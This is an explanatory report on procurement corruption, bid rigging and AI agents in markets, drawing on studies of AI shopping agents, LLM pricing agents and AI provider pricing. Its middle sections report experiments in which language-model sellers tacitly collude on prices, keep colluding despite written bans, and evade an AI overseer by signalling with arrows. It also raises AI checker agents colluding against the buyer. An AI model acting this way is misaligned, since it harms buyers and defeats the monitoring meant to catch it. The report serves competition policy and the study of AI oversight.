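The crackdown probably doesn't explain the whole drop in costs. Some subway lines are much harder to build than others, and the lira lost nearly a quarter of its value against the dollar between 1991 and the middle of the decade. But the currency alone can't explain a drop of more than half. Other estimates that Burguet and Che cite put the extra cost of corruption in Europe at 10 to 45 percent of the contract price.

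The OECD cites Québec's construction industry and Brazil's Operation Car Wash as cases where investigators found both corruption and collusion. In Brazil, a corruption inquiry led the competition authority to cartels among construction companies. Québec held a public inquiry, the Charbonneau Commission, and cases there continue. Canada's Competition Bureau prosecuted seven public procurement matters in 2024 and 2025, including rigged bids for paving in Québec and for infrastructure in Québec City. That count comes from Business at OECD's *Competition and Corruption in Public Procurement* (2026), a business lobby's response to the OECD paper of the same name.

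Corruption and collusion are much harder to detect when they occur together, because everyone who knows about the scheme has a reason to keep quiet. The warning signs are also ambiguous. In the European Union, the share of larger public tenders that attracted only one bid rose from about 23.5 percent in 2011 to over 40 percent in 2021. The increase could reflect collusion, favoritism, badly designed tenders or a lack of suppliers. The OECD adds that a single corrupt official can produce a pattern that looks like a cartel.

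Criminal investigators can't always share what they find with competition authorities. Italy's competition authority used wiretaps from a criminal inquiry to investigate suppliers that had rigged 24 tenders for the railway operator Trenitalia, and the courts allowed it. Latvia's supreme court recently ruled against using such evidence in a construction case.

### Do the remedies work?

**Rotating staff** makes promises of later favors less believable. Suppose a supplier gains g a year from an official's help and promises to repay it afterward with favors that cost b. The supplier will keep its promise only if it has enough future help to lose. If s is the chance that the official is still in the job next year, the condition is

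**b ≤ δ × s × g.**

With a δ of 0.95, a supplier can credibly promise up to 95 percent of its gain to an official who never moves, but only 47.5 percent to one who has a 50 percent chance of leaving each year. Tirole thinks this helps explain why organizations rotate managers and why France has a mobile corps of senior civil servants. But rotation does little to stop cash bribes paid in advance, and a new official is less likely to recognize a ring's habits.

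**Separate evaluation** means the person who judges quality doesn't know the prices or the bidders' names. Using the middle score of three evaluators also forces a supplier to win over two people instead of one. But an evaluator can't correct scoring rules that an official has already tailored to one firm. In *Rigging the Scores*, Chen (2025) estimates that anonymous evaluation of calls for tender could improve social welfare by 10 percent by removing suspicious scoring rules and attracting more bidders. This estimate comes from a statistical model, so it supports trying the idea but doesn't prove that it works.

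**Outside audits** let the buyer pay a smaller reward for honesty. A 10 percent chance of being caught by an audit and losing $15,000 deters the engineer as much as a $1,500 reward, so the city could reduce its reward from $2,500 to $1,000. Auditors and consultants have shorter relationships with the supplier than the engineer does, but they are expensive, see less of what goes on, and have to be checked themselves.

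**Whistleblower rewards** make it more expensive to keep witnesses quiet. Suppose two colleagues know what the engineer is hiding, and each could claim $1,000 for reporting it. The supplier spends $2 for each $1 of benefit a bribe provides, so keeping both colleagues quiet costs $4,000 of its $5,000 gain. The remaining $1,000 pays for a bribe worth only $500 to the engineer. Rewards can also encourage false accusations, so the city still has to check the evidence.

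Rival suppliers may know the most, but each would rather let another take the risk of complaining. If they organize a joint complaint, they also gain an opportunity to discuss prices. A firm in the scheme that confesses to bid rigging in return for leniency may expose its managers to prosecution for bribery. Business at OECD, whose members would benefit from gentler treatment, wants closer coordination between leniency and criminal cases. It notes that leniency applications in the countries surveyed fell from 577 in 2015 to 210 in 2020, though the decline covers all cartels and has several possible causes.

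Inviting more suppliers may not reduce corruption. The OECD cites research that found less corruption in more competitive markets, but *Corruption and competition in procurement* (Celentani and Ganuza, 2001) shows that having more potential suppliers may increase it.

The most direct remedy is to give officials less discretion, because an official who can't make exceptions has few favors to sell. Tirole uses this to explain why large organizations follow rigid rules even when everyone involved can see that a rule makes no sense in a particular case.

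To fight a ring, an official needs discretion to vary the size and timing of orders, invite an unfamiliar firm or cancel a suspicious tender. A corrupt official could abuse any of these powers. Standard procedures limit that abuse but make tenders easier for a ring to predict. The OECD recommends balancing discretion against standard procedures, which is sensible but gives little guidance.

A buyer could split the decisions between two offices. One would set the order size, timing and reserve price before any bids arrived, with enough freedom to surprise a ring. The other would open the bids and apply the rules mechanically. The first office could still tailor a tender to a friend, so its decisions would need the closest auditing. But it couldn't show anyone a rival's bid or sell a second chance to bid, which is the favor that most helps hold a ring together.

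### AI agents that shop

AI systems now do some purchasing work. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's shopping features are available to over 700 million weekly users, and that Amazon says 250 million customers have used its shopping assistant, Rufus. A supplier can't sway an AI agent with the prospect of a job, but sellers can still influence what it chooses.

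Two experiments that Affonso cites suggest how a buyer's agent could side with sellers. The ACES benchmark gave AI shopping agents a page of eight products. Claude Sonnet 4 chose from the top half of the page 77 percent of the time, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved similarly. The preference persisted when the agents got plain text instead of a web page. In the Magentic Marketplace study, agents tended to accept the first offer they received, so speed gave sellers 10 to 30 times the advantage that quality did.

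Other studies found that language models respond to keywords, high reference prices and decoys (poor options that make another product look better). Much stronger models have since replaced those tested in ACES, so the exact percentages may no longer hold.

Affonso simulated what could happen if businesses learned to exploit such habits. The model has six sellers, a platform that ranks their products and a shopping agent that follows a fixed formula. The platform decides how much its ranking depends on quality and how much on sellers' payments. The sellers decide how much to pay and how aggressively to write their product descriptions. The platform and the sellers learn by trial and error over 20,000 rounds, without communicating. Affonso defines consumer surplus as the quality of the chosen product minus its price.

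| Who learns | Consumer surplus | Change from the fair market |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody, and the platform ranks by quality | 0.303 | – |
| Only the sellers | 0.333 | 10% higher |
| Only the platform | 0.222 | 27% lower |
| Both | 0.191 | 37% lower |

Sellers did no harm by themselves because the better ones earned more per sale and so gained more from promoting their products. The harm depended on how much weight the platform's ranking gave to payments. The sellers' learning still helped consumers when Affonso fixed that weight at two thirds or less, but consumer surplus fell by 69 percent when the ranking depended only on payments. Affonso did not test weights between those two, so it is unclear where harm begins.

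Affonso calls this "vertical tacit collusion", but it is a different problem from collusion among AI sellers. The platform and sellers don't respond to each other's strategies or punish anyone. The model also holds sellers' prices constant, and consumers lose because they get worse products.

The claim that platform and sellers together do more than twice the expected harm is also weak. It depends on the 27 percent loss when only the platform learns. The platform earns money only from sellers' payments, and in that case the sellers pay nothing. Its income is zero whatever ranking it chooses, so it has no profitable strategy to learn.

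Product quality also has little effect on the simulated agent's choices. Under the formula's main settings, an agent without biases would choose the best product only about 5 percent more often than the worst. Consumer surplus would be roughly 0.14, lower than when the platform and sellers exploit the biased agent. Consumers do well in the fair market mainly because the platform puts the best products where the agent is likely to pick them. The model is therefore better evidence that whoever arranges the options has power over such an agent than of how much consumers would lose.

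### Biased or bought?

In Affonso's model, the buyer's agent is biased rather than bought. It makes the same mistake whoever benefits, and nobody pays it to change its choice. The platform takes the money instead. It is as if an honest engineer read only the top few bids in the pile and suppliers paid a clerk to put theirs on top.

A reward for honesty won't correct a bias. The buyer can instead shuffle the options, run the agent several times and take the product that wins most often. Shuffling stops any seller from profiting from a fixed position, but it can't add products that the platform left off the list. Human review helps only partly. In Affonso's simulation, consumers who overrode half of the agent's choices still lost 15 percent.

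Sellers are more likely to corrupt an AI agent through the company that runs it than directly. That company might take commissions from sellers or own the marketplace, as Amazon does with Rufus. The company therefore needs an incentive to keep the agent honest, such as a fee from the buyer combined with a ban on commissions. Affonso suggests preventing one company from running all of the marketplace, its rankings and the shopping agent.

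Auditors can test an AI agent on thousands of invented tenders, which they can't do with people. They can move a product up the list to see whether its position biases the agent's choice, then keep the list the same and vary the commission to see whether that changes the choice.

Using agents from several providers is the closest equivalent to rotating staff, but it may help less. The three models in ACES all favored the top of the page, so replacing one with another would not have removed the bias. A trick that fools a popular shopping agent can also work on everyone who uses it, whereas sellers may need a new trick when a city replaces its engineer.

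## What makes AI sellers collude, and what stops them?

Software can also do the selling, and it can learn to keep prices high without being told to. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and three co-authors let two Q-learning programs compete in a simulated market. The programs couldn't communicate and at first knew nothing about the market, so they learned only from the profit each price brought in. According to *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026), the programs typically captured about 70 percent of the extra profit that a monopolist could make over competing sellers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) explains that if one program cut its price, the other punished it, and then both returned to the high price.

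Critics whom Lee cites argue that such prices can also come from too little experimentation. A program may stop trying low prices before it learns that they are profitable. Ye's simulated sellers seem to have had this problem, since many could have profited by undercutting.

Q-learning programs need long training in the market where they will work, but language models don't. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods. They told each agent to maximize long-run profit and didn't mention collusion, yet prices rose above the competitive level. Prices rose further when they warned the agents against undermining profitability than when they encouraged the agents to experiment and pointed out that undercutting a rival increases sales.

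The agents' notes often mentioned avoiding a price war. When the researchers rewound finished runs, wrote this worry into an agent's notes and ran the market again, prices rose. Garra (2026) describes this experiment in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* and reports weaker results from repeating the basic setup with DeepSeek-V3.1. With the first instructions, prices were above the competitive level in 76 percent of runs but above the monopoly level in only about 5 percent. With the second, the average price was below the competitive level.

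### Patience, information and the number of sellers

Jussi Keppo and three co-authors tested what weakens this kind of collusion in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. Their sellers were copies of a fairly small DeepSeek model with costs of $1 a unit. A seller that undercut its rival won only some of the rival's customers, so even competing sellers made a profit. With two sellers, the competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price was $1.92. The table shows averages over ten runs.

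| The two sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both patient | $1.80 | 22% |
| Both short-sighted | $1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | 10% |
| One unable to see its rival's prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model | $1.78 | 21% |
| A language model and a trained Q-learning program | $1.51 | 2% |
| The same, with the program still learning | $1.58 | 8% |

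Most of this fits the basic condition for collusion, which every seller has to meet. The short-sighted seller maximized only its current profit and priced a little below its patient rival. In a typical run with unequal information, the seller that couldn't see its rival's prices stayed at $1.60. The other learned that undercutting this price brought no response, and settled at $1.55. Hiding prices from even one seller may therefore help buyers, although Australian drivers paid more after Coles lost access to its rivals' prices.

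Pairing a larger model with a smaller one only delayed collusion, from about 195 rounds to 458. The larger model held a fairly steady price from early on, and the smaller one eventually learned to stay close to it.

The same experiments suggest that a buyer needs more than one extra seller. Prices were 36 percent above the competitive price with three sellers, 11 percent above with four and 3 percent above with five. These percentages understate the markups because they all use the two-seller competitive price of $1.47, and competing sellers charge less when there are more of them. The next table uses the paper's demand formula to calculate the competitive price for each market.

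| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Above the competitive price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | $1.92 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | $2.00 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | $2.05 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | $2.10 | 15% |

Three sellers charged the full monopoly price. Five sellers did not settle on a common price within 1,000 periods, but even the lowest of their final prices averaged 15 percent above the competitive level. Collusion weakens with four or five sellers, but the reported 3 percent makes five sellers look much more competitive than they were.

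A smaller set of runs with GPT-5-mini produced higher prices. Two patient sellers charged $2.31, or 57 percent above the competitive level. Prices were still 36 percent above that level when one seller was short-sighted and 42 percent above it when the sellers had unequal information, so differences between sellers protected buyers much less than with the DeepSeek model.

The GPT-5-mini sellers charged buyers more than the DeepSeek sellers did but gained less from it. Their price of $2.31 was well above the monopoly price and lost them many customers. By the same demand formula, each made only about 7 percent more than it would have made by competing, while the DeepSeek sellers made about 47 percent more at $1.80.

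### Sellers that use different models

Real competitors may buy their pricing software from different companies. Lee put four sellers in a similar market, using the cheapest models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek with as little reasoning as each allowed. Four Claude sellers captured 79 percent of the extra profit from monopoly pricing, four Gemini sellers 72 percent, and four DeepSeek sellers 24 percent. GPT sellers captured none because their prices drifted above the monopoly level, much as GPT-5-mini's had.

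Having four sellers doesn't reliably prevent collusion, and mixing the models didn't reliably reduce it either. Adding Gemini sellers tended to make a market more collusive because they started with high prices and kept them high, while Claude sellers cut their prices when their rivals did. Only the market with one seller of each kind was significantly less collusive than the average market with identical sellers.

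Gemini raised the price but earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, which priced a few cents below it. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to a new price cut only about one time in five. Its rivals could therefore take some of its customers at little risk, but they had no reason to cut prices by more than a few cents. So a buyer may see sellers undercutting each other even when they aren't competing hard.

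### When AI systems do the buying too

In these experiments, the buyers were a demand formula. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) instead used five AI buyers and five AI sellers. Each lot of metal was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was $90. In each of 30 rounds, every buyer and seller could name a price for one lot, and a trade happened when a buyer offered at least as much as a seller asked.

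| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sellers could message each other | $90.52 | $451 |
| Sellers couldn't message each other | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages, with an overseer | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages, with pressure to make money | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, with both | $96.16 | $450 |

Sellers that could send messages tried to coordinate more often and asked for higher prices. The difference in the prices buyers paid was small enough to be due to chance. The sellers with messaging seem to have earned less because they made fewer sales. Dividing profit by the average margin suggests roughly 43 sales with messages and 79 without, out of a possible 150.

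The AI buyers evidently refused many high offers, which kept the sellers from gaining much by coordinating. But a buyer that turns down a $95 offer for metal worth $100 to it loses $5, so refusing makes sense only if it lowers later prices.

The overseer was another AI model that read the sellers' messages. The sellers' instructions included a warning that they would lose their trading licenses if they colluded. If the overseer found blatant collusion, the sellers' messages were limited to five characters, and some sellers then tried to coordinate with arrows. Oversight lowered the average price by about $4, but it made almost no difference once the chief executive sent a message threatening to shut down sellers that didn't keep their margins up. Monitoring messages was the wrong check, because sellers can each refuse to lower their prices without communicating.

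The average price was $91.44 when all the sellers ran GPT-4.1, $88.63 when they all ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and $89.37 when they ran a mixture of models. These differences are small compared with the variation between sessions.

### Instructions, fines and a disruptive entrant

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, telling GPT-5-mini not to collude cut the price charged by two patient sellers from $2.31 to $1.04, barely above cost. No profit-seeking seller would want to give that instruction, and a buyer usually can't check what instructions a seller has given its AI.

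The same model colluded despite a written ban in a different market. In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), pairs of sellers decided how much of each of several products to make. They often colluded by leaving some products to each other, a form of market allocation. Half the runs ended in severe collusion without any rules, compared with 44 percent under a written ban. GPT-5-mini colluded more with the ban than without it. Pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as identical ones.

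Fines were far more effective. A program checked firms' production quantities for signs of market allocation, then took 35, 75 or 100 percent of a firm's profit for the round, depending on its record. Severe collusion fell to 5.6 percent of runs. However, 81 of the 90 runs triggered at least one warning or fine. Outside a simulation, a public buyer would have to defend many of these penalties against firms that denied colluding.

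Garra similarly found that a warning lowered prices only somewhat, while subtracting expected damages from sellers' profits brought prices close to the competitive level. Adding an active third seller that priced at random lowered prices even more, to below the level that theory predicts for competing sellers facing such an entrant. This supports sponsoring an entrant, but few entrants could afford to price at random for long.

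### Sending customers to the cheaper seller

An online marketplace can reward price cuts by deciding which products customers see. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2020) starts with a rule that shows customers only the cheapest product. If sellers compete, each has to cut its price to be seen.

Patient sellers can get around this rule by taking turns. If they all charge the same high price, the marketplace has to choose one of them at random, so each gets its share of the sales over time. They can also rotate by having a different seller each period charge slightly less than the others. Collusion still holds if δ is at least 1 − 1/N, as in the basic model. Customers then lose the choice between products and still pay a high price.

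The same thing happened in simulations with two Q-learning sellers. When their products differed a lot, the simple rule lowered prices by 7 percent but left customers about 7 percent worse off because they had less choice. When the products were nearly identical, customers were 35 percent better off.

A second rule also takes past prices into account. The seller that wins the display spot keeps it as long as it doesn't raise its price and no rival undercuts it by more than a set amount, the protected margin. Suppose two sellers with costs of $17 a ton collude at $24, so each makes an average of $3.50 on every ton the marketplace sells. The marketplace sets the protected margin at $4.

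One seller can now charge $23.99, win the spot, and lower its price to $21 in the next period. To take the spot back, its rival would have to charge less than $17 and lose money. So the first seller makes nearly $7 a ton once and $4 a ton from then on, which is better than colluding however patient it is. With N sellers, undercutting always pays if

**protected margin ≥ collusive profit per ton ÷ N.**

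In theory, the price falls to $17, and customers don't end up paying $21. Both sellers want the spot, so they compete for it from the start, and the winner can't raise its price afterward without losing the protection. Like the minimum prices in Tsuchiura, the rule works by making it harder to punish a seller that cuts its price.

At its most effective, this rule lowered simulated prices by about 18 percent and made customers 25 percent better off, in the same market where the simple rule had hurt them. Customers' gain reached 50 percent when the programs could remember who held the spot. The published version, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023), attributes the low prices to the rule stopping the programs from taking turns winning customers and splitting the profit.

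When the protected margin was too large, the simulated sellers had trouble learning to compete because small price changes no longer affected their profits. The margin also protects the current seller from a rival whose costs are only slightly lower.

Marketplaces may not want to use the rule, since many take a percentage of sales and lower prices reduce their income. In one of the simulated markets, a marketplace would break even only if each 1 percent gain for customers brought in 2 percent more customers. A company or government that runs its own ordering website doesn't have this conflict, because it keeps the savings.

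### Auctions for bidders that learn by trial and error

First-price auctions make bid rigging harder for people, but they may make it easier for simple algorithms. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) studied Q-learning programs that bid to buy an item in repeated auctions. The programs learned to bid well below what the item was worth to them in first-price auctions, but not in second-price auctions.

In a first-price auction, a program does best by bidding just one step above its rival. If both happen to bid low after experimenting, neither has much reason to bid a lot more, so low bids can last. Telling bidders afterward what bid would have won made the auctions more competitive. With that information, a program can work out what other bids would have earned without trying them all. Lee cites a similar finding by Asker and co-authors that pricing algorithms could become competitive if they also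 learned from prices they hadn't charged.

This differs from the usual advice to use first-price auctions and reveal little because the two apply to different bidders. Suppliers that understand punishment can use published bids to catch cheats, while simple programs need the information to discover that undercutting is profitable. Language models that write notes about price wars are probably more like the suppliers that understand punishment. Most public buyers announce the contract price anyway, so a losing supplier already knows what it had to beat.

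### Algorithms that can't collude

Nisan and Zerah prove that two sellers end up charging close to the competitive price if both use algorithms that learn to avoid a price when some other price would have earned more in almost every past period. The sellers drop the highest prices first, because a slightly lower price always earns more. Once both have dropped those, they drop the next highest for the same reason, and so on.

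Many standard algorithms belong to this group, but Q-learning doesn't, because it also accounts for how today's price affects future profits. A Q-learning seller can learn that a price cut leads to a price war and avoid the cut, even though it would raise today's profit. Nisan and Zerah think any sufficiently clever seller could fall outside the proof for the same reason.

A buyer or regulator could in principle require sellers to use an algorithm from the safe group. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) cites proposals for auditing similar guarantees. Without such a rule, a seller has little reason to choose an algorithm that ignores the future.

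Collina and colleagues ask what happens if one seller in a market of AI agents goes back to setting prices by hand. They assume that the AI agents have settled into a stable collusive arrangement, and that the human does about as well over time as if they had picked the best single price in hindsight. In their model the cheapest seller wins every sale and production costs nothing. If the human takes over from a seller that was making no more than the median profit, the average price can be at most

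**(ln N + 1)/N**

of the highest possible price. That is 85 percent with two sellers, 52 percent with five and 33 percent with ten.

The limit falls with the number of sellers because each one's share of the profit gets smaller. If ten sellers share a price of $1, each makes 10 cents per sale on average. The others can keep a rational seller from undercutting by threatening to drop the price to 10 cents. A human who undercuts anyway triggers the price drop, which benefits customers.

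More human sellers lower the limit a lot, to about 9 percent with five, whatever the AI agents do. But if the AI agents can recognize which sellers are human and adapt to them, prices may stay high when only one seller is human, however many sellers there are.

Research by Assad and co-authors, cited by Lee, found that in local German markets with two gas stations, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software but not when only one had. In laboratory experiments cited by Collina and colleagues, prices also rose as more sellers used algorithms. A buyer may therefore benefit from keeping one supplier whose prices are set by a person, as long as that person doesn't simply follow the algorithms' prices.

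### How much do small simulations tell us about real sellers?

The German gas stations show that pricing software can raise prices in a real market, but they provide little evidence about language models. The evidence on language models comes from markets with two to five sellers, steady demand and, except in the double auctions, buyers that can't plan. The simulated sellers had no salespeople, reputations or legal departments. No customer in the pricing experiments delayed an order, combined several purchases or threatened to make the product itself.

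The results also vary widely between models and instructions. Four sellers captured from 0 to 79 percent of the extra monopoly profit depending on the model, so a figure such as 22 percent describes one model in one market. The finding that several models reached high prices without being told to collude is more convincing, because different research groups found this with different setups.

High prices alone don't prove that sellers are colluding. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, test for collusion by forcing one simulated power generator to compete and watching whether the others punish it and later return to their old bids. They also check whether prices fall when the generators put less weight on future profits and remember less. Some of their markets showed signs of tacit collusion, while others had high profits without clear evidence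 of it.

Most of the language models in these experiments were small, cheap or old by late 2026, and sellers can now use far more capable ones. A stronger model would be less likely to repeat GPT-5-mini's mistake of pricing above the monopoly level, so it could collude more profitably. It might also follow a ban on collusion more reliably. The existing experiments don't show which effect would be larger.

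A buyer can test a planned tender now, without waiting for better studies, by having several current models play its suppliers. It can run the tender hundreds of times and compare different order sizes, auction rules and disclosure policies. Before the buyer spends any money on the real tender, these tests could reveal a rule that makes collusion unusually easy, though they wouldn't predict the price that real suppliers will bid.

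## Could people, as buyers of AI services, keep AI providers competing?

A city that uses AI to review its pipe tenders has to worry about coordination at two levels. The companies that sell AI could together keep prices high or insist on the same contract terms. The AI agents could also cooperate against the city. If one agent writes a report on the bids and another checks it, the checker might approve work it should reject. In the pricing experiments, by contrast, the agents colluded for the benefit of the sellers they worked for.

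Most buyer measures work by changing what a seller earns, so they should affect AI companies more than AI agents, which normally don't keep what their users pay. The assessments in the table are inferences from theory and from evidence in other markets.

| Measure | Against AI companies that coordinate | Against AI agents that coordinate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Using several providers | Gives the buyer somewhere else to go | Helps if the models have different weaknesses |
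| Keeping a downloadable model ready | Limits the price they can charge | Provides a checker that the sellers don't control |
| Holding large tenders | Raises the gain from undercutting | Little effect |
| Taking sealed bids | Makes undercutting harder to notice | Little effect |
| Hiding who did the work | Stops graders from favoring a company | Makes it harder for agents to favor each other |
| Testing with known answers | Reveals cuts in quality | Shows whether a checker reports mistakes |

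### Prices and customers in late 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic spent the second half of 2026 in a price war. Woolf (2026) traces it step by step in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*. Both companies charge by the token, a short piece of text, with one price for text the model reads and another for text it writes. The table gives both prices per million tokens.

| Product line | Price in June or July | Price in late September |
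| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's Luna | $1 / $6 | $0.10 / $0.50 |
| OpenAI's Sol | $5 / $30 | $2 / $10 |
| Anthropic's Opus | $5 / $25 | $4 / $20 |
| Anthropic's Fable | $10 / $50 | $10 / $50 |

*What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the two companies released cheaper models within hours of each other on September 22. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) attributes falling prices to this rivalry and to cheaper downloadable models. The cost of renting AI chips rose over the same year, so the providers have a reason to want the price war to end.

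Fable's list prices stayed the same, but on September 1 Anthropic cut the price of rereading stored text from $1 to $0.25. A coding agent rereads the whole conversation at every step, and Woolf estimates that the cut made Fable 70 to 75 percent cheaper for this work. That estimate is probably too high if rereading accounts for most of the tokens rather than most of the spending. If 97 percent of the tokens are reread, 2 percent are new text and 1 percent are the model's output, the bill falls by about 44 percent.

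Providers would find it harder to settle on a common price partly because two models with the same list price may use very different numbers of tokens for the same job. But list prices are public, and rivals can respond within days, which would help colluders. In the basic model, four equal sellers can sustain collusion only if their discount factor is at least 0.75. Even if rivals take a month to respond and each company sees a 10 percent chance every month of dropping out of the competition, its discount factor is still about 0.9. The present price war therefore doesn't show that collusion would be impossible later.

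At least four developers had models close to the best available in late October. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 55, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 53 each (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

Many customers already buy from more than one provider. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) uses data from Ramp, which provides company payment cards. In October, 44.8 percent of Ramp's business customers paid Anthropic, 40.6 percent paid OpenAI, and 56.8 percent paid for any AI. At least 28.6 percent must therefore have paid both, which is about half of the businesses that bought AI. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI reached 6.3 percent, up from 4.1 percent a month earlier.

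Other sources support this, but some overstate how freely customers can choose. Okta's sign-on data for more than 20,000 organizations show that most enterprise customers used several AI platforms in June 2026, but Okta counts Microsoft 365 as one. *Companies spread AI across multiple models amid failures* (Knowles, 2026) cites data from the software company Datadog showing that 69 percent of companies run three or more models, though those models could all come from one developer.

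In a survey of chief information officers, 81 percent said they used at least three model families in testing or production, up from 68 percent a year earlier, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*. The figures match those in a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, in which 78 percent of companies used OpenAI's models in production and 44 percent used Anthropic's. But a16z, a venture capital firm, surveyed only 100 executives at very large companies, and it has invested in OpenAI, as The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* points out.

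Most buyers are too small to bargain. Kharazian finds that 1 percent of businesses supply 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. The median business spends about $16 per employee per month, compared with about $10,200 for the median firm in the top 1 percent. While everyone pays the same list price, the large customers' ability to leave also protects small ones, but private discounts would end that protection.

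### Downloadable models as a fallback

Some developers publish their trained models, so anyone with enough computing power can run them. These open-weight models give buyers an alternative that AI companies can't take away by agreeing among themselves.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how good this alternative is by finding when a closed model first reached each downloadable model's score. On December 3, 2026, the top downloadable model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. On a different index, from the research group Epoch AI, the lag has averaged four months since January 2026. The gap used to be much larger. On a scale used in SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, Meta's Llama 2 scored 39.9 when OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7.

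Suppose a company can review a contract for $2 with a downloadable model, and the best closed model's extra accuracy is worth $3 per contract to the company. Even if every closed provider colluded, they couldn't charge the company more than $5 a contract. A long lag between closed and downloadable models matters only if the newer model does something the buyer will pay for.

OpenAI seems to have felt this pressure. It cut Luna's price by 80 percent in July, and its own chart suggests that Luna would otherwise have been worse value than the downloadable DeepSeek V4 Pro. The pressure is weaker at the top of the market, where customers still pay for the leading models. Kharazian reports that 69.5 percent of business spending in October went to the Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra models, a slightly larger share than in September.

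A fallback like this only lowers the collusive price. Companies that run downloadable models for others can also make collusion harder to sustain, because they are sellers outside the ring. Moonshot itself charges $2 and $10 per million tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the same as OpenAI charges for GPT-6.1 Sol, so buyers would have to find a cheaper host to save much.

Rival providers may not have enough computing capacity for every customer who wants to switch. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling an earlier model, Kimi K3, in July because it had run out of capacity. Publishing the model lets other companies run it on their own chips. But if colluding providers doubled their prices and their customers all left at once, those chips would become more expensive too.

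The alternative also falls further behind every day. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published it on November 4 and 93 days behind by December 3. Moonshot can't withdraw a model that others have already downloaded, but it can keep the next one private. Buyers who rely on Moonshot to publish its models therefore have a good fallback for this year's work but may not have one next year. Those who can't use Chinese models, perhaps for security reasons, have to compare closed models with Ergo, which lags by six months.

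### Can buyers postpone and bundle AI work?

A company can delay translating its old records, but it can't delay helping customers whose product is broken. Most AI use seems closer to the second case. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, reports that businesses' AI use follows the working week. Sundays accounted for 9.8 percent of weekly tokens in late 2025 but only 6.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card payments in general. This suggests that employees start most of the work when they need it. It doesn't prove that the work is urgent, since some of what employees start on weekdays could have waited a month.

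Waiting to buy is unusually attractive while prices are falling. Kharazian finds that the average price per million tokens fell by 21 percent in one month, although some of the drop may come from customers choosing cheaper models. At that rate, a $100,000 job would cost $79,000 a month later. But this saving comes from existing competition. If providers colluded and prices stopped falling, a buyer would lose the main benefit of waiting when it most needed leverage. As in Snyder's model, it would have leverage only if it made up a large part of the market.

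Bundling has the same problem. Suppose four equal providers collude, and a customer with 1 percent of the market buys a year's worth of AI in one tender instead of buying monthly. The business at stake that month rises by only 11 percent, which raises the threshold for collusion from 0.75 to about 0.77. A purchasing group with 10 percent of the market would raise it to about 0.87, but even that wouldn't be enough to prevent collusion at ordinary interest rates.

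A yearly contract is also risky for the customer because prices may fall. If they fell by 21 percent a month, they would halve in three months. A buyer that wants to bundle its orders could promise a provider most of its work for a year but let the price vary, for example by tying it to the provider's current list price or to the price of running a named downloadable model. Tying it to a rival's list price would be less wise, because the provider would then gain from keeping that price high.

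### Do two agents built on one model count as two sellers?

Ten companies may offer contract-review agents built on the same model. Suppose each pays $6 per contract for the model and charges the customer $10. Competition between them can remove most of the $4 markup, but none of them can charge much less than $6. The customer should therefore count the companies that can set their own prices at each level, which here means ten for the agents and one for the model. This advice is an inference from the basic condition, and no study of AI services has tested it.

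In the pricing experiments, sellers that shared a model still reached high prices, even when they used two different sizes of it. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* argues that merger reviews should consider whether a deal would give competing pricing systems the same objectives, as well as the same algorithm. A buyer could ask its suppliers similar questions, but might not be able to check the answers.

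When agents check each other's work, who owns them matters less than how the models behave. A second copy of a model may miss the same mistakes as the first, even without intending to cooperate. Using a checker from another developer is a sensible precaution, but models from different developers can share a bias. The three shopping agents that all favored products at the top of the page came from three different developers.

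### Sealed bids for AI work

Developers can switch between models by changing a setting, as Woolf explains, so a buyer can easily try several on the same job. It could send 200 past tasks to each provider, have someone grade the answers with the providers' names removed, and ask each provider for a sealed price. The buyer would then weigh price against quality without knowing whose work it was judging.

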